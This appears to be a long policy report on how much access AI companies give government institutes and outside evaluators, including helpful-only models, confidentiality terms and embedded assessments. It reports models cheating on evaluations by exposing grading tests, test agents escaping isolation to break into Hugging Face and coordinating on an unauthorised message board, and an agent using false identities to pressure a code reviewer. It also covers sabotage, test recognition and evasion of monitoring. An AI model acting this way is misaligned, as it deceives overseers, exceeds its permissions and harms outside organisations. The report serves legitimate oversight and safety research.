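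In each test, the model worked on a research task that gave it opportunities to do a bad job on purpose. Another model played the user and supplied the results of any tool calls. An automated grader looked for sabotage, and the researchers read a sample of the cases it flagged. All the cases they read were false alarms, and they found no sabotage by any of the four models.

The result is weaker for GPT-5 because deliberate sabotage can look like an honest mistake. The model's chain of thought may reveal the intention, but the model can also omit it.

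Without the reasoning, it is also harder to tell whether a model has recognised a test. Souly and colleagues searched the models' reasoning and outputs for signs that they had. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered without reasoning first and 36.3% when it reasoned. For the early version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. A figure for GPT-5 wouldn't be directly comparable, because anyone who saw just its final answers could have missed suspicions that appeared only in its reasoning.

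Much of this study needed no special access. The researchers built a realistic imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, by inspecting the requests it sent to Anthropic's API. They took records of ordinary use from their own institute's staff. An independent group could do similar work on a public model, but would not have had access to the early version of Opus 4.5.

OpenAI had improved UK AISI's access by the time of Astra, letting it analyse the model's raw chain of thought. UK AISI found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models but still generally understandable. It also found that Astra followed instructions about what to put in its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra's reasoning may be less trustworthy as evidence.

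The access still had gaps. The ordinary user API provides summaries of the model's reasoning, but up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. UK AISI intended to use such summaries to monitor its cybersecurity tests. It also had limited time and couldn't finish testing how well Astra might evade monitoring during longer tasks.

### What the arrangement depends on

Both companies describe their work with the two governments as voluntary, so they have a large say in which versions the institutes receive and for how long. The EU's rules for general-purpose models, by contrast, give a regulator some power to demand access. Voluntary arrangements have advantages. OpenAI's engineers met UK AISI weekly and built new configurations for it, which a law that only required OpenAI to hand over a model wouldn't guarantee. But an institute that depends on goodwill has little recourse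 if a company offers it only a few days with a version that refuses.

Governments can change the terms too. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The new terms follow directions from the commerce secretary, and one stated aim is to help the government understand international competition in AI. The institutes may therefore stop studying the questions that outside researchers would study.

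The main argument for giving governments this access is that they have knowledge and facilities that others lack. In the o1 test, staff from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cybersecurity work, while staff from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. CAISI's 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from across the government can take part. A university would struggle to assess whether a model's answer reveals secret information about a weapon, because the people best able to judge may need a security clearance.

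This argument is strongest for weapons and serious cyberattacks, the subjects on which the institutes have concentrated their tests of less restricted models. It is much less relevant to who should study other uses of helpful-only models, such as the effects of helpful-only training on a model's character. UK AISI has broader interests, including persuasion and sabotage, but neither institute has undertaken to answer every question academics might have.

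Security requirements may also make access harder. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that government agencies would test Astra, it said it would recommend security controls to outside testers for higher-risk work. A government institute can probably afford these controls more easily than a small research group.

Much of what the institutes learn stays private. UK AISI withheld its biology findings on o1, so the public summary includes only the American results. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, but NIST's announcement gives none of the results. The Star's article describes a British tester getting an AI system to produce instructions for making a lethal mixture at home, but the reporters agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the system.

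There are good reasons not to publish working attacks and weapons advice, so the public gets some of the findings in general form. For example, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that every system UK AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass and that protection varied between companies. Independent researchers can't check this finding without the underlying tests. The institutes could often safely disclose more, starting with which version they tested, which safeguards were off and how often the model refused.

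## What private evaluators and outside experts have been given

By mid-2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. It appears to have had no special access over the following year, and in 2024 AI safety researchers complained that developers barely used outside evaluators. Google, a partial exception, let outside groups test a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks, with the option of turning its safety filters off.

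Some companies now use outside evaluators routinely. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists five evaluations METR ran in partnership with developers between mid-April 2025 and September 2026, four on OpenAI's models and one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Evaluators sometimes receive models with the safeguards removed, and a few have started working inside the companies. But the companies decide who gets which version, and they can usually influence what evaluators publish.

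### The deepest access each developer reports

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded how each company had let outsiders test its flagship model before release. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, updated the record for newer models. The table gives the deepest access any outside tester, including government testers, received. Entries marked "Survey" rely on a company's own answers to the institute's questionnaire.

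| Developer | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: helpful-only or base model | GPT-5.5: helpful-only or base model (survey) |
| Meta | Llama 4: nothing reported | Muse Spark: helpful-only or base model (survey) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: filters disabled (partly survey) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: relevant filters disabled (survey) |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: pre-release version; deepest level not stated | Claude Opus 4.7: pre-release version with full chain of thought; deepest level not stated |
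| xAI | Grok 4: helpful-only or base model (survey) | Grok 4.1: not specified |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: helpful-only or base model (survey) | GLM-5: no outside testing before release (survey) |
| DeepSeek | R1: nothing reported | V4: nothing reported |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: nothing reported | Qwen 3.5 Max: nothing reported |
| Mistral | Not covered | Mistral Large 3: nothing reported |

OpenAI's 2025 entry has no source label, but its wording matches the questionnaire's multiple-choice options, so it is probably a survey answer too.

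Some of the changes between editions may reflect which companies answered the survey rather than which gave access. In 2025, xAI told the institute that unnamed evaluators had been given a helpful-only or base model for more than five weeks. The company didn't answer the 2026 survey, and its documentation for Grok 4.1 doesn't specify what outsiders received. Z.ai answered both surveys. In 2025, it said that a research academy under China's industry ministry had tested its model with no limit on queries. In 2026, it said it had commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5 before release.

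Anthropic's entries are also incomplete. The company gave government testers helpful-only versions of some models in 2025, so a missing answer in the table doesn't mean nobody had such access.

"Helpful-only or base model" is a single option on the questionnaire, so a company that had lent out only a base model could also appear in the table's top category. OpenAI has certainly lent helpful-only models, but its reduced-refusal versions of GPT-5.5 may still have refused some requests.

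The table also records only the best access anyone received. SecureBio, for example, had to test GPT-5.5 with the model's own refusals in place. For Muse Spark, the institute names eight outside organisations, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and the cybersecurity company Irregular, but the entry doesn't show which of them had the helpful-only or base model.

The questionnaire listed two deeper levels of access, and no company reported giving either. One was an interface for training the model further without safety checks, and the other was direct access to its parameters or internal activity. Testers at the level below can send prompts and read the answers, but they can't train a helpful-only model on a dangerous task to see how much better it gets, which someone who stole the parameters could do.

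Outside evaluators also have limited time and computing. OpenAI and Google each said that their longest continuous period of outside access in the 2026 edition was between two and three weeks. Google's had been between three and five weeks the year before. OpenAI, Google and Meta all capped evaluators' usage, though at higher limits than for ordinary customers. UK AISI's experiments with token limits suggest that a cap could make even a helpful-only model look less capable than it is.

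### OpenAI's practice and its expert panels

OpenAI gives outsiders helpful-only versions of its models only when a test requires them. For GPT-5, organisations that tested cybersecurity and biosafety had versions with and without safety mitigations. Several others could read the model's raw chain of thought, which helped them look for scheming and deliberate underperformance.

OpenAI has also given individual experts access to helpful-only models. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it invited a panel of biology specialists to work through their own scenarios from start to finish with a helpful-only model. The specialists scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and, separately, a less experienced person. They also noted where it gave useful help with a particular step and where it gave only a general summary. OpenAI used their ratings when deciding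 to release both products and described the exercise in the system cards.

The panel needed a helpful-only model because a refusal halfway through a scenario would have hidden whether the model could help with the remaining steps. Its members could also pursue problems that a fixed set of questions would miss. But they were experts estimating what a novice could do. They might fill in a missing step without noticing, which would make the model seem more useful than it is, or dismiss advice as obvious when a beginner would need it.

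A controlled trial, in which some novices have the model's help and others don't, would test these estimates. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of such a trial for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI asked outsiders to review its experiments on gpt-oss, its open-weight model, rather than run their own. Over several weeks, it showed them test transcripts and details of how it had trained the model to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI changed the final training process based on their advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such reviewers can find mistakes in an experiment, but they depend on the company for all the data.

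OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI listed METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it. Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular weren't on that list, although OpenAI said it had no governance ties to any of the three. Paid evaluators can still be honest, but they have a reason to want to be hired again.

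### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" (helpful-only) version, the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to setting the model up as a coding agent, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire that METR had used earlier in the year.

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

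| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The railfree version couldn't solve the problem, because a model that never refuses can still cheat. METR's summary gives no separate results for that version, and refusals were probably a minor obstacle on software tasks.

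METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Although METR had unusually good access to the model, its main conclusion rested partly on the general trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text before publication. METR says both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential information, and that METR didn't change any conclusions or the tone because of the review. But it says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. For that reason, METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

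### What testers are allowed to publish

OpenAI's legal right to block publication comes from confidentiality agreements. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One clause lets testers use their results in research and academic publications if the use isn't commercial and OpenAI approves it in writing first. Testers can't reveal confidential information without OpenAI's prior written permission.

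The definition of confidential information includes "Non-Public Models and outputs thereof" and anything a tester creates or discovers by using those models. A model, version or snapshot counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the proposed publication date.

For an ordinary pre-release model, the restriction may do little more than delay publication. Once the model is released, testers can run the same tests on the public version, and OpenAI says they can publish those results without its approval. But a helpful-only version is never released, so under this definition its outputs stay confidential no matter how long the public version has been available.

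Suppose a tester finds that a helpful-only model correctly answers 70 out of 100 questions about working with dangerous viruses, while the public version refuses 90 of the 100. After release, the tester can repeat the test on the public version and report its refusal rate, but needs OpenAI's permission to report the helpful-only model's score. Without that permission, readers would learn that the public version refuses most of the questions, but not how many the model could answer correctly if it didn't refuse.

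Under another excerpt, most confidentiality obligations end two years after the information is disclosed. This excerpt seems to come from a different kind of agreement, since it refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party", while the clauses above refer to a "Supplier". The supplier excerpts contain no time limit, so the two-year limit may not apply to a contracted evaluator.

Even where the limit applies, it helps only a little. A researcher who received information in June 2026 could not disclose it until June 2028. GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out less than a year apart, so by then the findings would be useful mainly for checking the company's past safety claims. Trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets, and OpenAI could plausibly claim that its method of making a helpful-only model is a trade secret. The claim would be weaker for a simple test score, but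 a small non-profit might not want to contest it in court.

The agreement with the two-year limit has several other exceptions:

- Researchers can publish non-commercial or academic work based on the version available to the public. The clause expressly excludes results from other versions.
- They can use information that is already public, such as a helpful-only score that OpenAI has printed in a system card.
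- They can use information they already had, or that they lawfully received from somebody else.
- They can use information that colleagues with no access to OpenAI's secrets have developed independently. For example, those colleagues could run a similar experiment on an open-weight model.
- They can disclose what a law or court order requires, but they have to make reasonable efforts to limit the disclosure.

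None of these lets a researcher freely publish a new finding from a helpful-only model. Publishing one normally requires OpenAI's approval until the two years are up.

The supplier agreement also makes its own terms confidential, so an evaluator may be unable to tell readers exactly what it has signed.

OpenAI has approved some substantial publications, including METR's and Irregular's reports on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. OpenAI says it reviews them for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR's experience with Sol supports this. But outsiders can see only the reports that OpenAI approved. If it had refused to approve one, the evaluator might not have been able to say so.

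Other companies keep similar control over what evaluators publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lets evaluators publish after a review and possible redactions, while Google writes its own summary of their findings and has the final say over it. The terms can also vary between projects. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

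### Evaluators inside the companies

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a company with some of its staff's access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, was a step toward this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared confidential information about how they used AI in their own work.

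METR investigated whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust. METR needed the agents the companies use for this investigation, not helpful-only versions.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and dropped out. The companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing details were highly relevant to its conclusions.

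METR is unusually frank about how depending on the companies' goodwill affected what it wrote. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It ran a second exercise from August to October 2026.

In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised more access. Anthropic said it would bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said embedded evaluators at his company would get "employee-like access."

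Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Faculty had already worked on biosecurity for Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic acknowledges the standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and that it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

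OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. Depending on the project, the assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord on AI safety, in which it had agreed to independent assessments.

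Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment, or the systems meant to control them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The team will have access to selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and related data, and it plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable.

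Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to "a handful" of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI is covering the computing costs, but Transluce isn't accepting payment. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions.

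METR will run two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Goodfire's work sounds closest to white-box access, but the announcements don't specify whether its researchers can change a model's internals or only examine them.

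### Who chooses the scope and the staff

The main criticism of these agreements is that OpenAI controls too much of the investigation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, points out that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they talk to. It also reports that OpenAI has acknowledged METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had said that independent experimenters would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

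Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee with a complaint about management might therefore keep quiet.

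Apollo also can't publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers and explain how the refusal affects the conclusions.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and says it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assessment, says the company is giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

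Some of these controls have reasonable grounds. A company has to check the people it lets near its source code, and Transluce says OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Control over the scope of an assessment is harder to justify, because a company could steer assessors away from its worst problems without interfering with their findings. As a partial remedy, Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

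In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, but argues that the arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It is still much better than what outsiders had in the summer, when two METR researchers and a colleague from another non-profit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

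The published terms for the four OpenAI projects don't mention helpful-only versions. Apollo's training checkpoints could include some from before refusal training, and Transluce's internal-only model could in principle be helpful-only, but neither organisation says so. The projects mostly concern how models behave when OpenAI trains and uses them, so helpful-only versions may not suit this work.

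Employee-like access wouldn't necessarily include helpful-only models. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they restrict these models to employees who apply with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time. At a company with that rule, an outsider with an ordinary employee's permissions would still have to apply. If Transluce's internal-only model turns out to be helpful-only, Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing the results.

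## The case for keeping access narrow

OpenAI says little about why it is cautious about lending out helpful-only models, beyond calling such access sensitive. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), who favor wider access, list the dangers more fully in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, then argue that companies can probably manage them.

### The risks of lending a helpful-only model

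Someone who wants a public model's help with an attack has to get past its refusals, its classifiers and the monitoring of their account. A helpful-only model with its classifiers off requires no such effort, so a thief or a dishonest tester could use it immediately. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to help carry out a cyberattack.

The damage would depend on what was stolen. A person with a stolen login could use the model until the developer noticed and closed the account. If the parameters were stolen, the developer would have no way to get them back, and whoever had them could run the model on their own computers indefinitely, with nobody watching, and could train it further on dangerous tasks.

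Each organisation given access adds another chance of a leak. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking the model. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 5% with five organisations and about 40% with 50. The 1% is invented, and a careful institute may do much better. But a university group with no security staff may do worse, so the risk could grow faster than the number of organisations. The benefits probably grow more slowly, because the twentieth team to test a model for biological risks will mostly find what the others have found. On this reasoning, a company should start with a few well-protected testers who have the most relevant expertise, and stop adding more fairly soon.

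Testers also learn things that would help attackers. An evaluator who can train the model and examine its classifiers may discover which attacks work and which requests the classifiers miss. If the findings leaked, anyone could use them against the public product until the company fixed the weakness. That can take a while. Anthropic, for example, had to redesign part of its safeguard system after government testers found one universal jailbreak. Charnock and colleagues also mention that a company's reputation could suffer if worrying behaviour became public. Though this would harm the company, it is a poor reason for secrecy, since the public has an interest in knowing about the behaviour.

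Companies also worry about trade secrets. Testers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to infer its size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. But these concerns mostly apply to deeper kinds of access. A tester who only sends prompts and reads answers probably learns little more about a model's design from the helpful-only version than from the public one. Charnock and colleagues put helpful-only versions in the lowest of their three levels of access.

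Giving outsiders access also takes staff time. Somebody has to set up the accounts, negotiate the contract, check the testers and answer their questions, often in the weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues point out that the few people at a company who know how to do this securely may be busy. They suggest using standard terms to reduce negotiation and appointing one person to deal with the evaluators. This would help with a handful of organisations, but it wouldn't give a company the staff to vet hundreds of academics, and the special configurations that OpenAI built for UK AISI would be hard to offer at that scale.

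### What went wrong in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal tests of how well its models could exploit software flaws. AI agents in those tests escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained a limited amount of private data, and no human directed them to do it.

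A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. In its initial disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said both had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* calls them "guardrail-free", which goes further than OpenAI's wording. The models may not have been fully helpful-only.

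Later that month, UK AISI had an incident of its own. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations (AISI's *Incident Report*). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused. UK AISI stopped the runs within an hour of raising the alarm and has found no resulting harm.

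Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35. These counts don't give reliable rates for the two models, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused things it had left online.

The Hugging Face break-in also led Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to a total of three outside organisations (SC Media). A "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside evaluator it had been working with, had left the models connected to the internet.

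The conditions of the tests were different in ways that help to separate the possible causes.

| | OpenAI | UK AISI | Anthropic and Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Reduced for cybersecurity | Not stated | Safety training intact |
| Misuse filters | Off | Off | Off |
| Internet | Blocked, but agents got out | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| How the tester found out | Security alert, days after the break-in | Security alert, during the tests | Later review of transcripts |

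### Whether missing refusals did the harm

Anthropic's case is the best evidence that missing refusals weren't the main cause. Anthropic says the models that broke into real organisations had their usual safety training and "were not the 'helpful-only' versions". Refusal training mostly teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but in all three incidents a tester had given the model a legitimate task, and the harm came from how the model carried it out.

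Refusals and filters could still have prevented the OpenAI incident by stopping the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the filters on its public products would have flagged the agents' work on the test as unsafe. But a test of hacking ability measures very little if hacking is blocked. If testers have to switch these protections off, the model has to be contained some other way.

Instructions seem to have mattered a lot. After the incident, OpenAI ran the same kind of test and measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure outside the task. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI replaced the bare test set-up with the software and system prompt from its public products. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary. UK AISI hadn't told its agents to keep their internet use within the task or to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't seen a need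 to. In its later simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, a more explicit instruction nearly eliminated malicious actions.

Problems with the tests also contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. The set of 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board they had created. UK AISI had also misconfigured some of its prompts, which could lead an agent to conclude wrongly that it had to break the rules to succeed. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

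Both organisations also noticed the problem too late. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI staff had also missed signs. In late May, a team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, and on 27 June on-call staff looked into an alert and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

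The missing safeguards made the incidents possible, but the harm also required a route to the internet and nobody watching closely enough to close it. OpenAI similarly concludes that tests in its own research need strong isolation if they have to run without the usual safeguards.

### What this means for lending models out

Advocates of narrow access can draw considerable support from these events. OpenAI and UK AISI have far more money and security expertise than a typical university department, and neither kept its agents under control. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The Anthropic incidents arose from a misunderstanding between two organisations, and such misunderstandings become more likely as more organisations get involved.

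The precautions have also become more demanding. When OpenAI tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and gives it tools, it now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning. UK AISI is adding finer controls on network traffic, live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. An outside group running the same tests would presumably need similar protections, which few small groups could build themselves.

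But a ban on lending models to outsiders wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, the worst of the three, because it happened inside the developer. Transformer points out that employees who already have access to unrestricted models are a danger too, since a malicious one could misuse the models or give their parameters to a foreign government. Giving outsiders access adds to this risk, but companies would have to manage it even if they lent no models.

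The incidents also all involved agents that could run code and were trying to break into computers. Much research on helpful-only models doesn't require such agents. A biologist can grade a model's written answers, and a psychologist can study how helpful-only training changes its character, without giving it any tools. A model that can only write answers can't attack Hugging Face on its own. The events of July therefore strongly support strict conditions on cybersecurity tests with agents, but they are a much weaker argument against letting an outsider ask a helpful-only model questions.

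### Lending access without handing over the model

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators use the model through an interface while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. This protects against the worst outcome, a permanent leak of the model, about as well as the developer's own security does. An evaluator whose laptop is stolen might lose a password, which the developer can cancel. Deeper access can also work this way, with the evaluator sending instructions to the developer's machines and getting back measurements of the model's internal activity.

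Charnock and colleagues then borrow a set of controls from industries where outsiders regularly inspect sensitive systems. Companies could use:

- temporary accounts that switch themselves off on an agreed date
- permissions limited to what each evaluator's role requires
- logs of who connected, which files they opened and what they did
- confidentiality agreements and written rules for the evaluation
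- background checks, escorts and supervised reading rooms for work on site.

OpenAI has already tried something close to the last of these. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and describe the arrangement in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them use its models at unusually high rates to analyse the transcripts. It could remove non-public information from their report, and the investigators could tell readers if they thought something important was missing. The arrangement shows that a company can let outsiders see very sensitive material at short notice, but it involved only three people, from organisations OpenAI knew well.

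*Expanding External Access* came out in January 2026, before the incidents, and its case for these controls rests on analogy. Financial regulators and drug inspectors do use escorts and access logs, but what they inspect can't write an attack plan. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the more advanced tools, which allow a model to be studied without exposing its secrets, need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale. They are confident about the ordinary controls, and that confidence seems justified for trade secrets and stolen parameters.

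The controls can also conflict with the independence of the test. OpenAI has given some outside evaluators "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Evaluators have good reason to want this, since a company that can read their questions could train its next model to do well on them. But a company that keeps no record can't check later whether somebody misused the model. An independent body could hold the logs and open them only if there were grounds for suspicion, but it would then have to protect a collection of dangerous answers.

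### Misuse of the answers

Interfaces and contracts protect least against misuse of the model's answers. If a helpful-only model gives a tester a workable plan for producing a toxin, closing the account the next day won't take the plan back. A confidentiality agreement will deter someone who cares about being sued, but not someone who is planning a murder.

Background checks reduce the chance that someone who plans to misuse the model gets access, and logs raise the chance of catching them. Logs work best when somebody reads them promptly, which is difficult when every legitimate prompt also looks alarming. An escort who isn't a virologist may not be able to tell a test question from a real plan.

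Limiting each evaluator to what they need would help more, but a fully helpful-only model is poorly suited to this because it answers everything. A researcher studying cyberattacks doesn't need its advice on pathogens. The developer could restore its biology classifiers for that researcher, or offer a version with reduced refusals in just one field. Either would leave a dishonest tester with much less to misuse. But some research, such as a study of how refusal works across many subjects, needs the unrestricted version.

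How much an untrustworthy tester would gain also depends on what is available elsewhere. Open models with their safeguards removed already circulate, and OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking abilities of the models in the July attack. If so, keeping a particular helpful-only model secret protects people only for a limited time, though that time may still be valuable because it lets defenders prepare.

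### The record so far

There appears to be no public report of an outside tester leaking or misusing a helpful-only model. The nearest case involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users because of its hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported in April, citing Bloomberg, that a handful of people in a private online chat had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. They got in partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor.

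The case Fortune reported supports one of the main worries about lending. The company kept the parameters on its own servers, but unauthorised people still used the model, and a contractor with some legitimate access gave the others a way in. Nothing in Fortune's account suggests that the model was helpful-only, that the contractor was a safety tester, or that anyone took the parameters.

The clean record is mildly reassuring at best, since so few outsiders have had access to these models. If there had been 20 loans and no leaks, the chance of a leak could still be as high as 14% per loan, at the 95% confidence level. Some misuse would also go unnoticed. Two of the three organisations in the Anthropic incidents detected nothing until Anthropic told them, and a tester who copied down an answer would leave even less of a trace.

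Companies may not have to disclose a leak. Transformer quotes commentator Mackenzie Arnold, who thought even the attack on Hugging Face seemed to fall below the threshold for mandatory reporting in the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

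## The case for making access a duty

Supporters of a duty can acknowledge all of these dangers and still object to letting the company decide the terms of access. A company that chooses the testers, which version they get and how long they have it can obtain a reassuring result even if nobody lies.

When access is voluntary, a company that gives outside testers more access can easily look worse than one that gives less. Suppose one company gives an outside team five days with the public version of its model. The model refuses half the team's questions, and the team has no time to write new ones. The team truthfully reports that it found no evidence of dangerous abilities. A rival gives testers two months with a helpful-only version and gets a more alarming report, though its model may be no more dangerous.

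The first company's terms are plausible. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time a team can run public benchmarks and try basic attacks, but it usually can't build tests specific to the model or rerun tests that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep their access after a newer model comes out, so that others can replicate results and companies can't just publish their best runs.

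### What the EU Code promises evaluators

The EU's AI Act imposes an obligation of this kind by requiring companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

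The Code's rules on access are in two appendices to its safety chapter, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the official English text. Under Appendix 3.4, a company that has signed must give its evaluation teams:

- "adequate access" to the model, including, as appropriate, its chain of thought and internal activity
- relevant information, such as the system prompt, training data and past test results
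- enough time, for which the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as suitable in most cases
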